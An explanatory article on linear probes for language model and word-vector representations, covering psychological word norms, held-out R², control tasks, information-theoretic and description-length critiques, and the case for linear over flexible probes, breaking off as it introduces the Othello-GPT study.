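# Regularised linear probes with many psychological targets: what they can and cannot reveal about language model representations

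## Representations, probes and psychological word ratings

A linear probe is a small regression model trained to predict a property of a word or text from the numbers a language model uses to represent it. The property may be grammatical, such as whether the word is a noun, or psychological, such as how pleasant people find the word, whether they can see or touch the thing it names, or how old they were when they learned it. Psychologists have collected such psychological data for tens of thousands of English words. By training one probe for each property, researchers can profile which properties are easy to predict from a representation. Most profiles so far cover single English words. The early ones describe fixed word vectors, and since 2026 researchers have also made them for the inner layers of large language models.

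### From words to vectors

Language software replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers, because a program cannot do arithmetic on the word itself. This vector is the word's representation, and its numbers are derived from the words that appear nearby in large amounts of text. fastText, a method from Facebook's research laboratory, adjusts the vectors to predict which words appear near one another. GloVe, from Stanford University, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together and fits the vectors to those counts. With both methods, words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. A typical vector has 300 numbers, and no single number has an agreed meaning, so researchers use probes to find out what information the vectors contain.

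A word's vector depends on the text it was learned from as well as the method. In *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) worked with ten sets of text-based vectors, including GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and GloVe vectors from Twitter, which represent the same words differently. They also built vectors from people's free associations and from brain recordings.

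fastText and GloVe vectors are static, meaning that each word has one vector wherever it occurs. "Bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A large language model begins in much the same way, by looking up a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector with the help of the other tokens. The vector of a token at a given layer is its hidden state. One word therefore has as many representations as the model has layers, and each of them shifts with the sentence around it.

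To compare hidden states with a list of single words, researchers must decide what context, if any, to put each word in. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tried three options on ten models, which had between 24 and 64 layers and between 1,024 and 5,376 numbers in each hidden state. They presented the word alone, at the end of a fixed question ("What is the meaning of the word [word]?"), and in 50 sentences from a collection of web pages, averaging the word's hidden states over those sentences. When a model split a word into several tokens, they also averaged the hidden states of those tokens. Putting the word at the end of the question makes sense because, in GPT-type models, a token's hidden state can draw only on the tokens before it.

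Researchers also have to choose which layers to probe. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) looked for word valence in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, by training a separate probe on every tenth layer.

### What a norm is

A norm is a dataset that gives one value per word for one property, such as valence, the pleasantness of a word. For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) paid people on a crowdsourcing site to report how they felt while reading each word, from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), and told them to go by their first reaction. Most words received ratings from around 20 people. The researchers then reversed the scale, so that high numbers mean pleasant, and averaged the ratings for each word. "Happiness" scored 8.48, "sunshine" 8.14 and "murder" 1.48. They collected ratings of arousal, the intensity of the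 emotion a word provokes, in the same way, and "insanity" scored 7.79 and "grain" 1.6.

Concreteness is the degree to which people can experience what a word names through their senses and actions. In *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman told their raters that you can point to a couch and demonstrate jumping, but you need other words to explain justice. They published average ratings on a 5-point scale for 37,058 words, most with at least 25 ratings. The instructions stressed all the senses, but the raters relied mostly on sight and touch, so the ratings don't quite measure what the researchers asked about. For example, "deafening" averaged only 1.41.

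Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert (2012), in *Age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words*, asked people to estimate when they had learned each word. These estimates are still ratings, even though they are given in years. Another age-of-acquisition norm measures performance, using a multiple-choice vocabulary test that researchers gave to students from fourth grade to college.

Response times, too, measure participants' performance rather than their opinions about words. In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters and press one key if it is a word and another if it is a nonword, such as FLIRP. *The English Lexicon Project* (Balota, Yap and colleagues, 2007) ran this task with 816 participants on 40,481 words and as many nonwords, which gave 34 responses per string. The average participant took 788 milliseconds. Each word's norm is its mean response time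 over correct responses, excluding extremely fast and slow ones.

A third kind of norm is computed from text, without participants. Word frequency is a count of how often a word occurs in some body of text, such as film subtitles, usually on a logarithmic scale. Contextual diversity is a count of how many documents contain the word. Of the 58 norms that Tikhomirova and Wulff used, 16 measure frequency or the variety of a word's contexts, and another 14 record speed or accuracy in timed tasks. Most of the rest are ratings. Tikhomirova and Wulff count only those 16 as coming from text, but their list also includes a measure of how close a word's neighbours in meaning lie, which they define through co-occurrence, also a text statistic. The kind of norm matters when interpreting a high score, because it is much less surprising that a probe can predict frequency from vectors made out of text than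 that it can predict valence.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between raters. If half of them give a word a 1 and the other half a 5, its norm is 3, a rating nobody chose. Pollock (2017) found that for nearly every word in the middle of the concreteness scale, the mean does not reflect the judgments that participants made. Ambiguous words are one obvious source of such splits. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, had people rate 379 ambiguous words both alone and with a meaning attached, as in "ball (sphere)" and "ball (dance)", but most norms cover only the word alone. A static vector also merges a word's senses, though not necessarily in the same proportions as the raters did.

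### One probe from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether valence is readable from a set of word vectors. The researcher lists the words that have both a vector and a valence rating. The vectors go into a table, one row per word, and the ratings go into a column beside it. Fitting the probe means finding one weight for each column of the table, so that multiplying a word's numbers by the weights and adding up the results comes as near as possible to its rating. In the notation of Hussain and colleagues,

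$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{w}$$

where **M** is the table of vectors, **w** the list of weights and **ŷ** the list of predicted ratings. In practice there is usually a constant to add as well. The fitting changes only the weights. The vectors stay as they were.

This toy example uses real ratings but invented word vectors, each with two numbers instead of hundreds. Suppose fitting on many words gave weights of 3 and −1 and a constant of 5, which is about the average valence in the norm (5.06).

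| Word | Vector | Prediction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| happiness | (1.0, −0.3) | 5 + 3.0 + 0.3 = 8.3 | 8.48 |
| sunshine | (0.8, −0.6) | 5 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 8.0 | 8.14 |
| murder | (−1.1, 0.4) | 5 − 3.3 − 0.4 = 1.3 | 1.48 |
| lovable (not used in fitting) | (0.7, −0.5) | 5 + 2.1 + 0.5 = 7.6 | 8.26 |

The last row is the one that counts. The first three words helped to set the weights, so it is no great achievement that the predictions for them are close. "Lovable" played no part, and the probe still puts it well up the pleasant end. (Had the researcher left the scale in its original direction, with 9 for unhappy, every weight would have changed sign and the predictions would have been exactly as good.)

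Real studies follow the same procedure with bigger tables. For example, *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) used fastText vectors for German words to predict norms for valence, arousal, concreteness, age of acquisition and a few other properties, with most norms covering about 1,000 words. It fitted each probe on 80% of the words and tested it on the remaining 20%. Like nearly all the profiling studies, it used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

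### Held-out R²

The usual score for a probe is R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from guessing the mean rating ȳ for every word. The score is "held-out" when both sums include only words that were not used in fitting.

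This example uses five held-out words and two made-up probes. The words' ratings come from an older valence norm by Bradley and Lang, as Warriner and colleagues quote them, and are given here as whole numbers.

| Word | Rating | Probe A | Squared error | Probe B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jail | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| insecure | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| industry | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
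| kitten | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| joke | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 7 | | 46 |

The mean rating is 5, and guessing 5 every time gives squared errors of 9, 9, 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 36. Probe A scores 1 − 7/36 = 0.81. Probe B scores 1 − 46/36 = −0.28. The score can be negative despite the "squared" in its name. Here it means that probe B did worse than the constant guess, mainly because it predicted an unpleasant rating for "kitten".

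Negative scores occur in practice. Hussain and colleagues got a median R² of −0.04 for vectors made from brain recordings. These vectors covered few words and often had nearly as many dimensions as there were rated words. In that case, a probe can find weights that fit the training words by chance and fail on all others. Tikhomirova and Wulff deliberately produced the same failure by shuffling the ratings among the words, which left no real relationship for the probe to find, and got scores between −0.58 and −0.01.

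The German fastText probes scored at the high end, with a mean held-out R² of .67 and individual norms between .50 and .82. Older studies often report a correlation instead, which makes the fit look better. Warriner and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Bestgen and Vincze estimated a word's valence from the ratings of its 30 nearest neighbours in a space built from word co-occurrences. The estimates correlated with human ratings at r = .71. Squaring that gives .50, the highest R² the estimates could reach even after the best linear rescaling.

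A probe's score on a single split into training and test words depends partly on luck, since the test words may happen to be easy. Five-fold cross-validation reduces this problem. The researcher divides the words into five equal parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. The final score is the average of the five. Tikhomirova and Wulff did this with 4,000 words at a time, fitting each probe on 3,200 words and testing it on 800. They repeated the procedure with ten random draws of words to get 50 scores for every combination of norm, model, layer and context.

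The largest hidden states in this study have 5,376 numbers, so a probe has more weights to fit than words to fit them on. Without a penalty, a regression of that size can generally reproduce its training ratings perfectly, even when they have been shuffled, so only its score on held-out words is informative. Choosing the strength of the penalty by looking at the test words would tend to inflate that score slightly. Both this study and that of Hussain and colleagues therefore use nested cross-validation, which splits the training words again to choose the penalty before the probe is tested.

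The score also depends on the input. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's data, giving the model a sentence instead of the bare word raised the median R² by about 0.11. Readers need to know the layer, the context and the words to interpret an R² for "valence in Gemma".

### Present, linearly readable, used

When a probe does well, people tend to conclude that the model "represents" or "encodes" valence. That can mean three different things.

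Information about a property is *present* in a representation if some function of the representation, however complicated, can predict that property for new words better than a constant guess. It can be present even if that function is hard to find or compute.

The information is *linearly readable* if a linear probe can predict the property on held-out items, and held-out R² directly measures how linearly readable it is. All linearly readable information is present in the representation, but information can be present without being linearly readable. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that linear probes can detect only what a representation encodes linearly.

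The model *uses* the information if its later computation, and ultimately its output, depends on it. A probe only reads the representations, so its score cannot show whether the model uses the information. Davies and Khakzar describe testing this by altering the information in the hidden states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The question applies to a language model's hidden states but not to a stored table of fastText vectors, because no later computation follows from the table.

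## The argument for linear probes over flexible ones

A linear probe can miss information that a small neural network would find in the same vectors. Researchers accept this because they want the score to reflect the representation, and a more capable probe can score well by doing some of the computation itself. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, chose linear probes for this reason. They had trained a small network to solve spelled-out sums such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))". The network read one symbol at a time, updating a hidden state of 15 numbers, and it did well on sums it had not seen.

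Hupkes and colleagues wanted to know how the network computes these sums. It might keep a running total, adding or subtracting each number as it arrives, or it might work out each bracket separately and combine the results later. The two methods require it to store different values. After "three" in the sum above, the running total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, while the value inside the current bracket is −1. The researchers trained one probe to predict the running total from the hidden state at every step and another to predict the bracket value. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket value. They concluded that the network roughly keeps a running total, though the match was poor for sums whose brackets nest to the right.

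They kept the probes linear because a probe "should merely read out" information and leave complex computation to the network. If the hidden state retained enough about the symbols so far, a powerful probe could do the remaining arithmetic itself and score well on both quantities, and nobody could tell from the comparison which one the network had computed.

The argument behind the choice has four steps:

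1. A probe's score should describe the representation and not the probe.
2. A flexible probe can compute the target itself, so its success may be its own doing.
3. A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers it finds.
4. The representation therefore deserves the credit when a linear probe succeeds.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still describes linearity as a restriction that limits a probe's ability to learn the task independently of the representation.

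### How a flexible probe computes a target

A probe's only input is the vector, so even a flexible probe cannot use information that the vector lacks to predict a property on new data. The claim, sometimes made, that a flexible probe can learn a property absent from the representation is therefore false if taken literally. But a flexible probe can combine several pieces of information in the vector into a feature that the representation doesn't encode explicitly.

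The smallest example needs two bits. Suppose a representation describes short phrases by whether the adjective is pleasant (*a*) and whether a "not" precedes it (*b*). The target is whether the whole phrase is pleasant, which is true when exactly one bit is 1. This function is called exclusive-or.

| Phrase | *a* | *b* | Target | Best linear probe | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
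| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| not bad | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Half of the phrases with a pleasant adjective are pleasant, and so are half of those with an unpleasant one, so *a* alone does not help predict the target. Neither does *b*, nor any weighted sum of the two. The best linear probe therefore predicts 0.5 for every phrase and has an R² of 0. A probe that can also multiply the bits predicts every phrase correctly, as does a neural network with two hidden units, which can compute max(0, *a* + *b*) − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

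Suppose the representation gains a third number, which is 1 for pleasant phrases and 0 for the rest. A linear probe can then score perfectly by giving this number a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. The third number adds no information, because *a* and *b* already determine it, but it puts pleasantness in a form that a linear probe can read. Only the linear probe detects this change, because its R² rises from 0 to 1 while the flexible probe's is 1 both times.

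The rule *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is correct for "kind", "not kind" and any other phrase that the representation encodes in the same way. A flexible probe that learns this rule is not overfitting to the training words, so it also scores perfectly on held-out words, even though the probe did the computation itself.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) studied models that process series such as weather and electricity data. It used probes to predict simple statistics of a stretch of data, including its volatility. Small neural network probes already reached their highest scores at the first layer, where the model has done little more than project the raw data into a vector. According to the paper, such a probe can undo the projection, recover the raw data and compute the variance directly. Linear probes improved only at the feed-forward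 layers. Someone using only the neural network probes would conclude that the model contributes nothing on volatility beyond the raw data.

Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example of a flexible probe. Some image-captioning systems train a language model to write captions from the output of a frozen vision model. Formally, the language model is a probe and captioning is its task, but hardly anyone would take fluent captions as evidence that the vision model represents English grammar.

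### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, an early language model whose vectors depend on context, and part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45, choosing common tags more often. Each word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so if "run" is assigned the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb even where it is a verb.

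The control task gives each word a random tag, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can still do well on test sentences, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, so a selective probe is good at real tagging but bad at memorising random tags.

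They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text, using ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

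The linear probe scores 97.2% on the real task and the one-layer network scores 97.3%, but on the random tags the network is 21.6 points ahead. The network's score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network does nearly as well on labels with no linguistic content.

However, the linear probe also memorises. It got 71.2% of the random tags right, so a probe that can only weight and add can still learn the task. With 45 tags to choose from, it has 45 weights for every number in the vector, which leaves a lot of room for memorising. Restricting it to rank 10, so that all its decisions go through ten weighted sums of the vector, lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also made probes more selective at the right strength.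 Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way of regularising probes, did not reliably help the networks.

Linear probes did not always do best. In a harder task, the probe has to find the word on which a given word grammatically depends. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on this task and 82.4% on its control. The one-layer network scored 92.3% on the task but did even better, 93.0%, on the meaningless control. Hewitt and Liang still take the network's higher accuracy on the grammatical task as a sign that ELMo holds some syntactic information that a bilinear function cannot extract.

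They also compared the probes' mistakes. The network often labelled the second word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often. They guess that the network picked up one cue for plurals and another for names and combined them, much as the flexible probe combined *a* and *b*. They propose thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

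Selectivity also has a weakness, because accuracy on a control task depends partly on how clearly the representation marks word identity. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, since its labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If only the probe were learning, its accuracy should have been the same on both. Instead, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 48.75% on GPT-2 to 35.76% on the copy, and a neural network's fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. Memorising a word's tag requires recognising the word, which was harder in the random-weight copy.

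The method needs changing for psychological norms because the test words never appear in the training set, and memorised labels don't help predict their ratings. The nearest equivalent is a baseline with shuffled ratings, like Tikhomirova and Wulff's.

### Boosted trees and the leftovers of a linear removal

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) shows how much the results of linear and flexible probes can differ on the same data, though it studies models that predict the properties of molecules, not language models. Steier wanted to know how much these models represent about the arrangement of a molecule's atoms, apart from its composition (which elements it contains and in what proportions). He ran 2,000 small molecules through each model, used linear regression to predict the resulting vectors from composition, subtracted the predictions, and probed what was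 left.

As a check, he used the average mass of a molecule's atoms as the target, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression scored about −0.003 on what remained after the subtraction, as expected if the subtraction had worked. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same data.

The subtraction removes only the part of the vector that is linear in composition. Suppose molecules contain 0, 1 or 3 oxygen atoms, equally often, and one number in the vector is the square of this count, which is 0, 1 or 9. The best-fitting straight line is (22/7) × count − 6/7, and subtracting it leaves 0.86, −1.29 and 0.43. These remainders are uncorrelated with the count, so a linear probe scores 0. But each count leaves a different remainder, so a decision tree can recover the count exactly with two splits.

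The trees found real signal in the leftovers, so Steier goes too far in calling their scores inflated and saying that the leftovers should contain no relevant signal. But it would be a mistake to read those scores as evidence about the arrangement of atoms. After a linear removal, a linear probe, unlike a flexible one, tests what the researcher meant to test. The same would be true if someone removed word frequency from word vectors by linear regression and then probed the remainder with trees.

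Elsewhere the choice often matters less, partly because flexible probes need a lot of data to find a nonlinear rule. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear probes with two-layer networks on frozen language models. With 565 examples, the network did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384, it did better in all 12, but never by more than 0.032 on a score from 0 to 1. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed the image-and-text model CLIP for spatial relations. A network extracted more than a linear probe from the early layers but had lost its advantage by layer 10. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of probe in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* and drew the same conclusions from each. Most norms cover a few thousand words, closer to the smaller dataset in *Anticipating Errors*, so a flexible probe for norms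 may just as easily do worse than a linear one as overstate what the model represents.

### What a linear probe's success proves

If a linear probe scores well on held-out words, the target is linearly readable, but it doesn't follow that the model learned to represent it linearly.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. They took pairs of random numbers, turned each pair into 256 values with fixed random cosine functions, and passed these through a small neural network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's output recovered the original pair almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. With enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth target. The probe only had to find that sum,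 because the random features had already done the complicated computation by accident.

To separate the cases, they ran the regression in reverse to measure how much of the representation's variance the two original numbers explain. The numbers explained 99% of the variance in a network of 1,024 units trained with weight decay to report the pair, but only about 20% in the random network, although forward R² was close to 1 for both. A probe can therefore score highly even when its target accounts for only a small part of the variance in the vectors.

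Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's contextual layers with untrained ones but kept the trained word vectors underneath. A linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for the trained first layer and 96.6% for the second. Judged on accuracy alone, training the contextual layers seems to have made almost no difference. Selectivity separates the three representations better, at 20.6 for the untrained network, 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second.

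For psychological norms, random features are probably less of a problem at the bottom of a model than higher up. Valence is not a smooth function of spelling, so random features of the letters should not reveal it. But once a probe can read valence from a model's word vectors, it may also be able to read it from an untrained layer above them. A probe's score therefore measures what can be read from a layer's representation, and finding out what the layer added requires a comparison with the layers below or with an untrained model.

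### The objection from information theory

All of this assumes that a probe should be kept from doing too much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the assumption. Researchers usually say they want to know how much information a representation contains about a property, and information theory has an exact measure of that, mutual information:

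$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Here *Y* is the target and *X* the representation. *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the target, the uncertainty about it in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation and makes perfect use of it. Nobody can make perfect use of it in practice, so researchers train a probe and measure how uncertain its predictions leave them. A probe can never do better than perfect use, and its result is therefore a lower limit:

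$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - H_{\text{probe}}(Y\mid X)$$

A better probe brings the limit closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference, in these terms, between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task, so they call the choice between them a false dichotomy. In the exclusive-or example, the two bits contain the answer, and a linear probe's score of 0 is a bad estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since memory is a large part of knowing a language. On the mislabelled company names, they reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who uses it is less likely to misjudge the representation.

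They followed their own advice and trained 50 networks for each estimate, keeping the best. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. Vectors from the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and plain fastText vectors to 0.39, so the information about context in BERT's vectors removed only 0.16 bits more.

The objection is correct about information, but the same mathematics makes information a poor thing to measure here. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation can increase the information that data carry about a target:

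$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;f(X))$$

for any function *f*. BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more about its grammar than the sentence does. They don't contain less either, because different sentences practically always get different vectors, from which one could in principle recover the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues draw the conclusion themselves: BERT contains exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text, whatever it has learned.

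A word norm has one value per word, so any representation that gives each word its own vector determines the norm completely. A lookup table from vectors to ratings would give every rating correctly, even if the vectors were random. Random vectors, fastText and the hidden states of a large language model therefore all contain full information about valence, and comparing their information content would show no difference.

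Pimentel and colleagues' estimates also show that even a very good probe's results depend on how easily it can learn from the vectors, as well as on the information they contain. For Basque, fastText vectors left less uncertainty than BERT's (0.29 bits against 0.36). Yet a BERT vector identifies the word, and hence its fastText vector, so it must contain at least as much information. BERT's vectors were harder for the networks to learn from with the sentences available. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that research turn to how easily a probe can extract information, which they call ease of extraction but do not try to define.

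*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) suggests that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hewitt and Liang compare a probe's result with its result on random targets, while Pimentel and colleagues compare it with the result on a simpler representation. The paper argues that the two controls are equivalent as long as they are randomised.

### Usable information

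Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define ease of extraction in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. Measured by mutual information, the message contains everything about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it.

Their measure therefore names its user. Let V be the set of predictors that the user is able to apply. The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which the representation improves the best prediction within that set:

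$$I_{V}(X \to Y) = H_{V}(Y) - H_{V}(Y\mid X)$$

*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) is the smallest average penalty that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing *X*, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) is the smallest it can achieve when it sees *X*. The penalty for each case is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability (or, for continuous ratings, the density) that the predictor gave to the true value. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two quantities is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Decrypting a message does this, as did adding the third number to the two bits.

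There is an exact link to R². Let the predictors in V be bell curves with a variance of ½, centred on a linear function φ(*x*) of the vector. The penalty for a rating *y* is then its squared distance from the prediction plus a constant:

$$-\log p(y) = (y-\varphi(x))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\pi$$

Without the vector, the best prediction is the mean, and the average penalty is the variance of *Y* plus the constant. With the vector, it is the smallest mean squared error that a linear function can reach, plus the same constant. Subtracting one from the other gives

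$$I_V(X\to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{MSE}_{\min} = R^2\cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

So the R² of the best linear probe, multiplied by the variance of the ratings, is the information about the norm that a linear user can extract. It measures this usable information directly, rather than being a poor estimate of mutual information. Held-out R² estimates the best probe's R² from a limited number of words and is usually somewhat too low, which is also why it can be negative even though usable information cannot.

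Xu and colleagues also prove that such estimates become reliable when the size of the linear predictors' weights is capped. Their upper bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so using four times as many words halves the bound. Ridge regression restrains the weights in a similar way, with a penalty instead of a cap.

The definition does not say which V to choose. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information, but whether the usable information is low depends on V. There is a good case for a linear V at a model's final layer, because the model itself applies a linear map to that layer to produce its output. The case is weaker for earlier layers. Davies and Khakzar report the opposing view that a probe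 should resemble the model it examines, because the rest of the model, which is highly nonlinear, will use the information.

### Counting the cost of the probe

Another way to measure ease is to allow the probe any amount of flexibility but penalise that flexibility. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a list of vectors with their labels and Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, she can save bits on every label that the probe predicts well. A label with a predicted probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe yet, so the total has to include the bits needed to send it to him.

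Voita and Titov calculate the length of this message in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, and a weight takes fewer bits if it doesn't need to be precise. In the online code, she sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next batch, up to 0.2% of the data. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process, roughly doubling the data each time. A probe that learns from few examples soon reduces the number of bits needed per label.

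They applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a probe that accuracy had shown to be unselective, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Variational code, real / control (kilobits) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
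| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, yet they still take more bits. The probe can learn both tasks, but it needs a more complicated rule or more examples to learn the random tags.

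This weakens the case for linear probes, because it shows that a flexible probe can give a sensible answer if the researcher counts the bits sent. It also shows that ease can be measured in more than one way. In the exclusive-or example, a linear user can extract no information from the two bits, because the rule requires a multiplication. A small network could learn the same rule from a handful of phrases, so sending it would take few bits.

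### Complexity and the linear line

*Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model's complexity is what matters and linearity is only a rough stand-in for it. The paper is about neuroscience, where researchers fit similar models to relate brain recordings to features of what a person sees or hears, but most of its reasoning also applies to language model probes.

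In their view, the right restriction depends on the research question. Any model that predicts held-out data can be used to test whether brain activity contains information about a feature, but a researcher who wants to compare sets of features has a reason to limit the model's power. A powerful model could turn the features of a neural network's early layer into those of a late layer, removing the difference the researcher wanted to measure. Profiling a representation across many norms mostly involves comparing one norm with another, one layer with the next, or fastText with GPT, so the case for linear probes is stronger there than in a search for any trace of a property.

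Ivanova and colleagues also object that linear models can be too permissive. A regression over every recording site in a brain region can exploit faint patterns that no downstream neuron could detect. They say ridge regression in particular may be "overly greedy" because it spreads weight over many inputs. In the visual cortex, a linear model can decode the orientation of lines from large-scale biases in the scan that are separate from the brain's own processing of orientation. The equivalent for language models would be a probe that decodes valence from thousands of tiny contributions that the model never combines.

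They propose reporting how complex a probe is, rather than only whether it is linear, and discuss three measures. The number of parameters is easy to count, but it is the same for a probe that uses five inputs and one that uses five hundred, if both had the same inputs available. Description length differs between those two probes but requires an agreed way of encoding them. The number of training examples needed to reach a given score is easy to compare across kinds of probe but may not reflect how much a probe can express. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this view, since their rank-10 linear probe was more selective than their full linear probe, and the two differ only in complexity.

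Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a mathematical reason to think linear functions are special. Two models can produce identical outputs for every input and still have different numbers in their final hidden states. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, the two sets of states differ only by a reversible linear mixing of the numbers and a shift. Since the mixing is arbitrary, a sensible family of probes should be able to give the same scores before and after it.

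Linear probes pass this test because a change in the weights can undo the mixing. The ridge penalty weakens this slightly, because stretching a coordinate changes the size of the weight it needs. A family of decision trees of limited size does not pass, because each split uses only one number. Lee and Kondor show that the only families that pass and have a limited number of coefficients are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of numbers, such as the *ab* that solves exclusive-or.

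Linear probes are thus the simplest useful probes, and the next step up in polynomial degree requires far more coefficients. For the largest hidden states in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, a linear probe has 5,377 coefficients, including the constant, while a full degree-2 probe would have more than 14 million.

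## What a linear probe misses

A linear probe may score badly because the representation lacks the information, or because it holds the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The exclusive-or example was an invented case of the second problem, which has also occurred in trained networks. The best-documented case is a network that had learned a board game.

### Black and white, mine and yours

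In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a square can switch between black and white many times in one game.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an 8-layer GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, without a board, colours or rules, and had to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. A copy trained without any games that open on C5 still reached an error rate of 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

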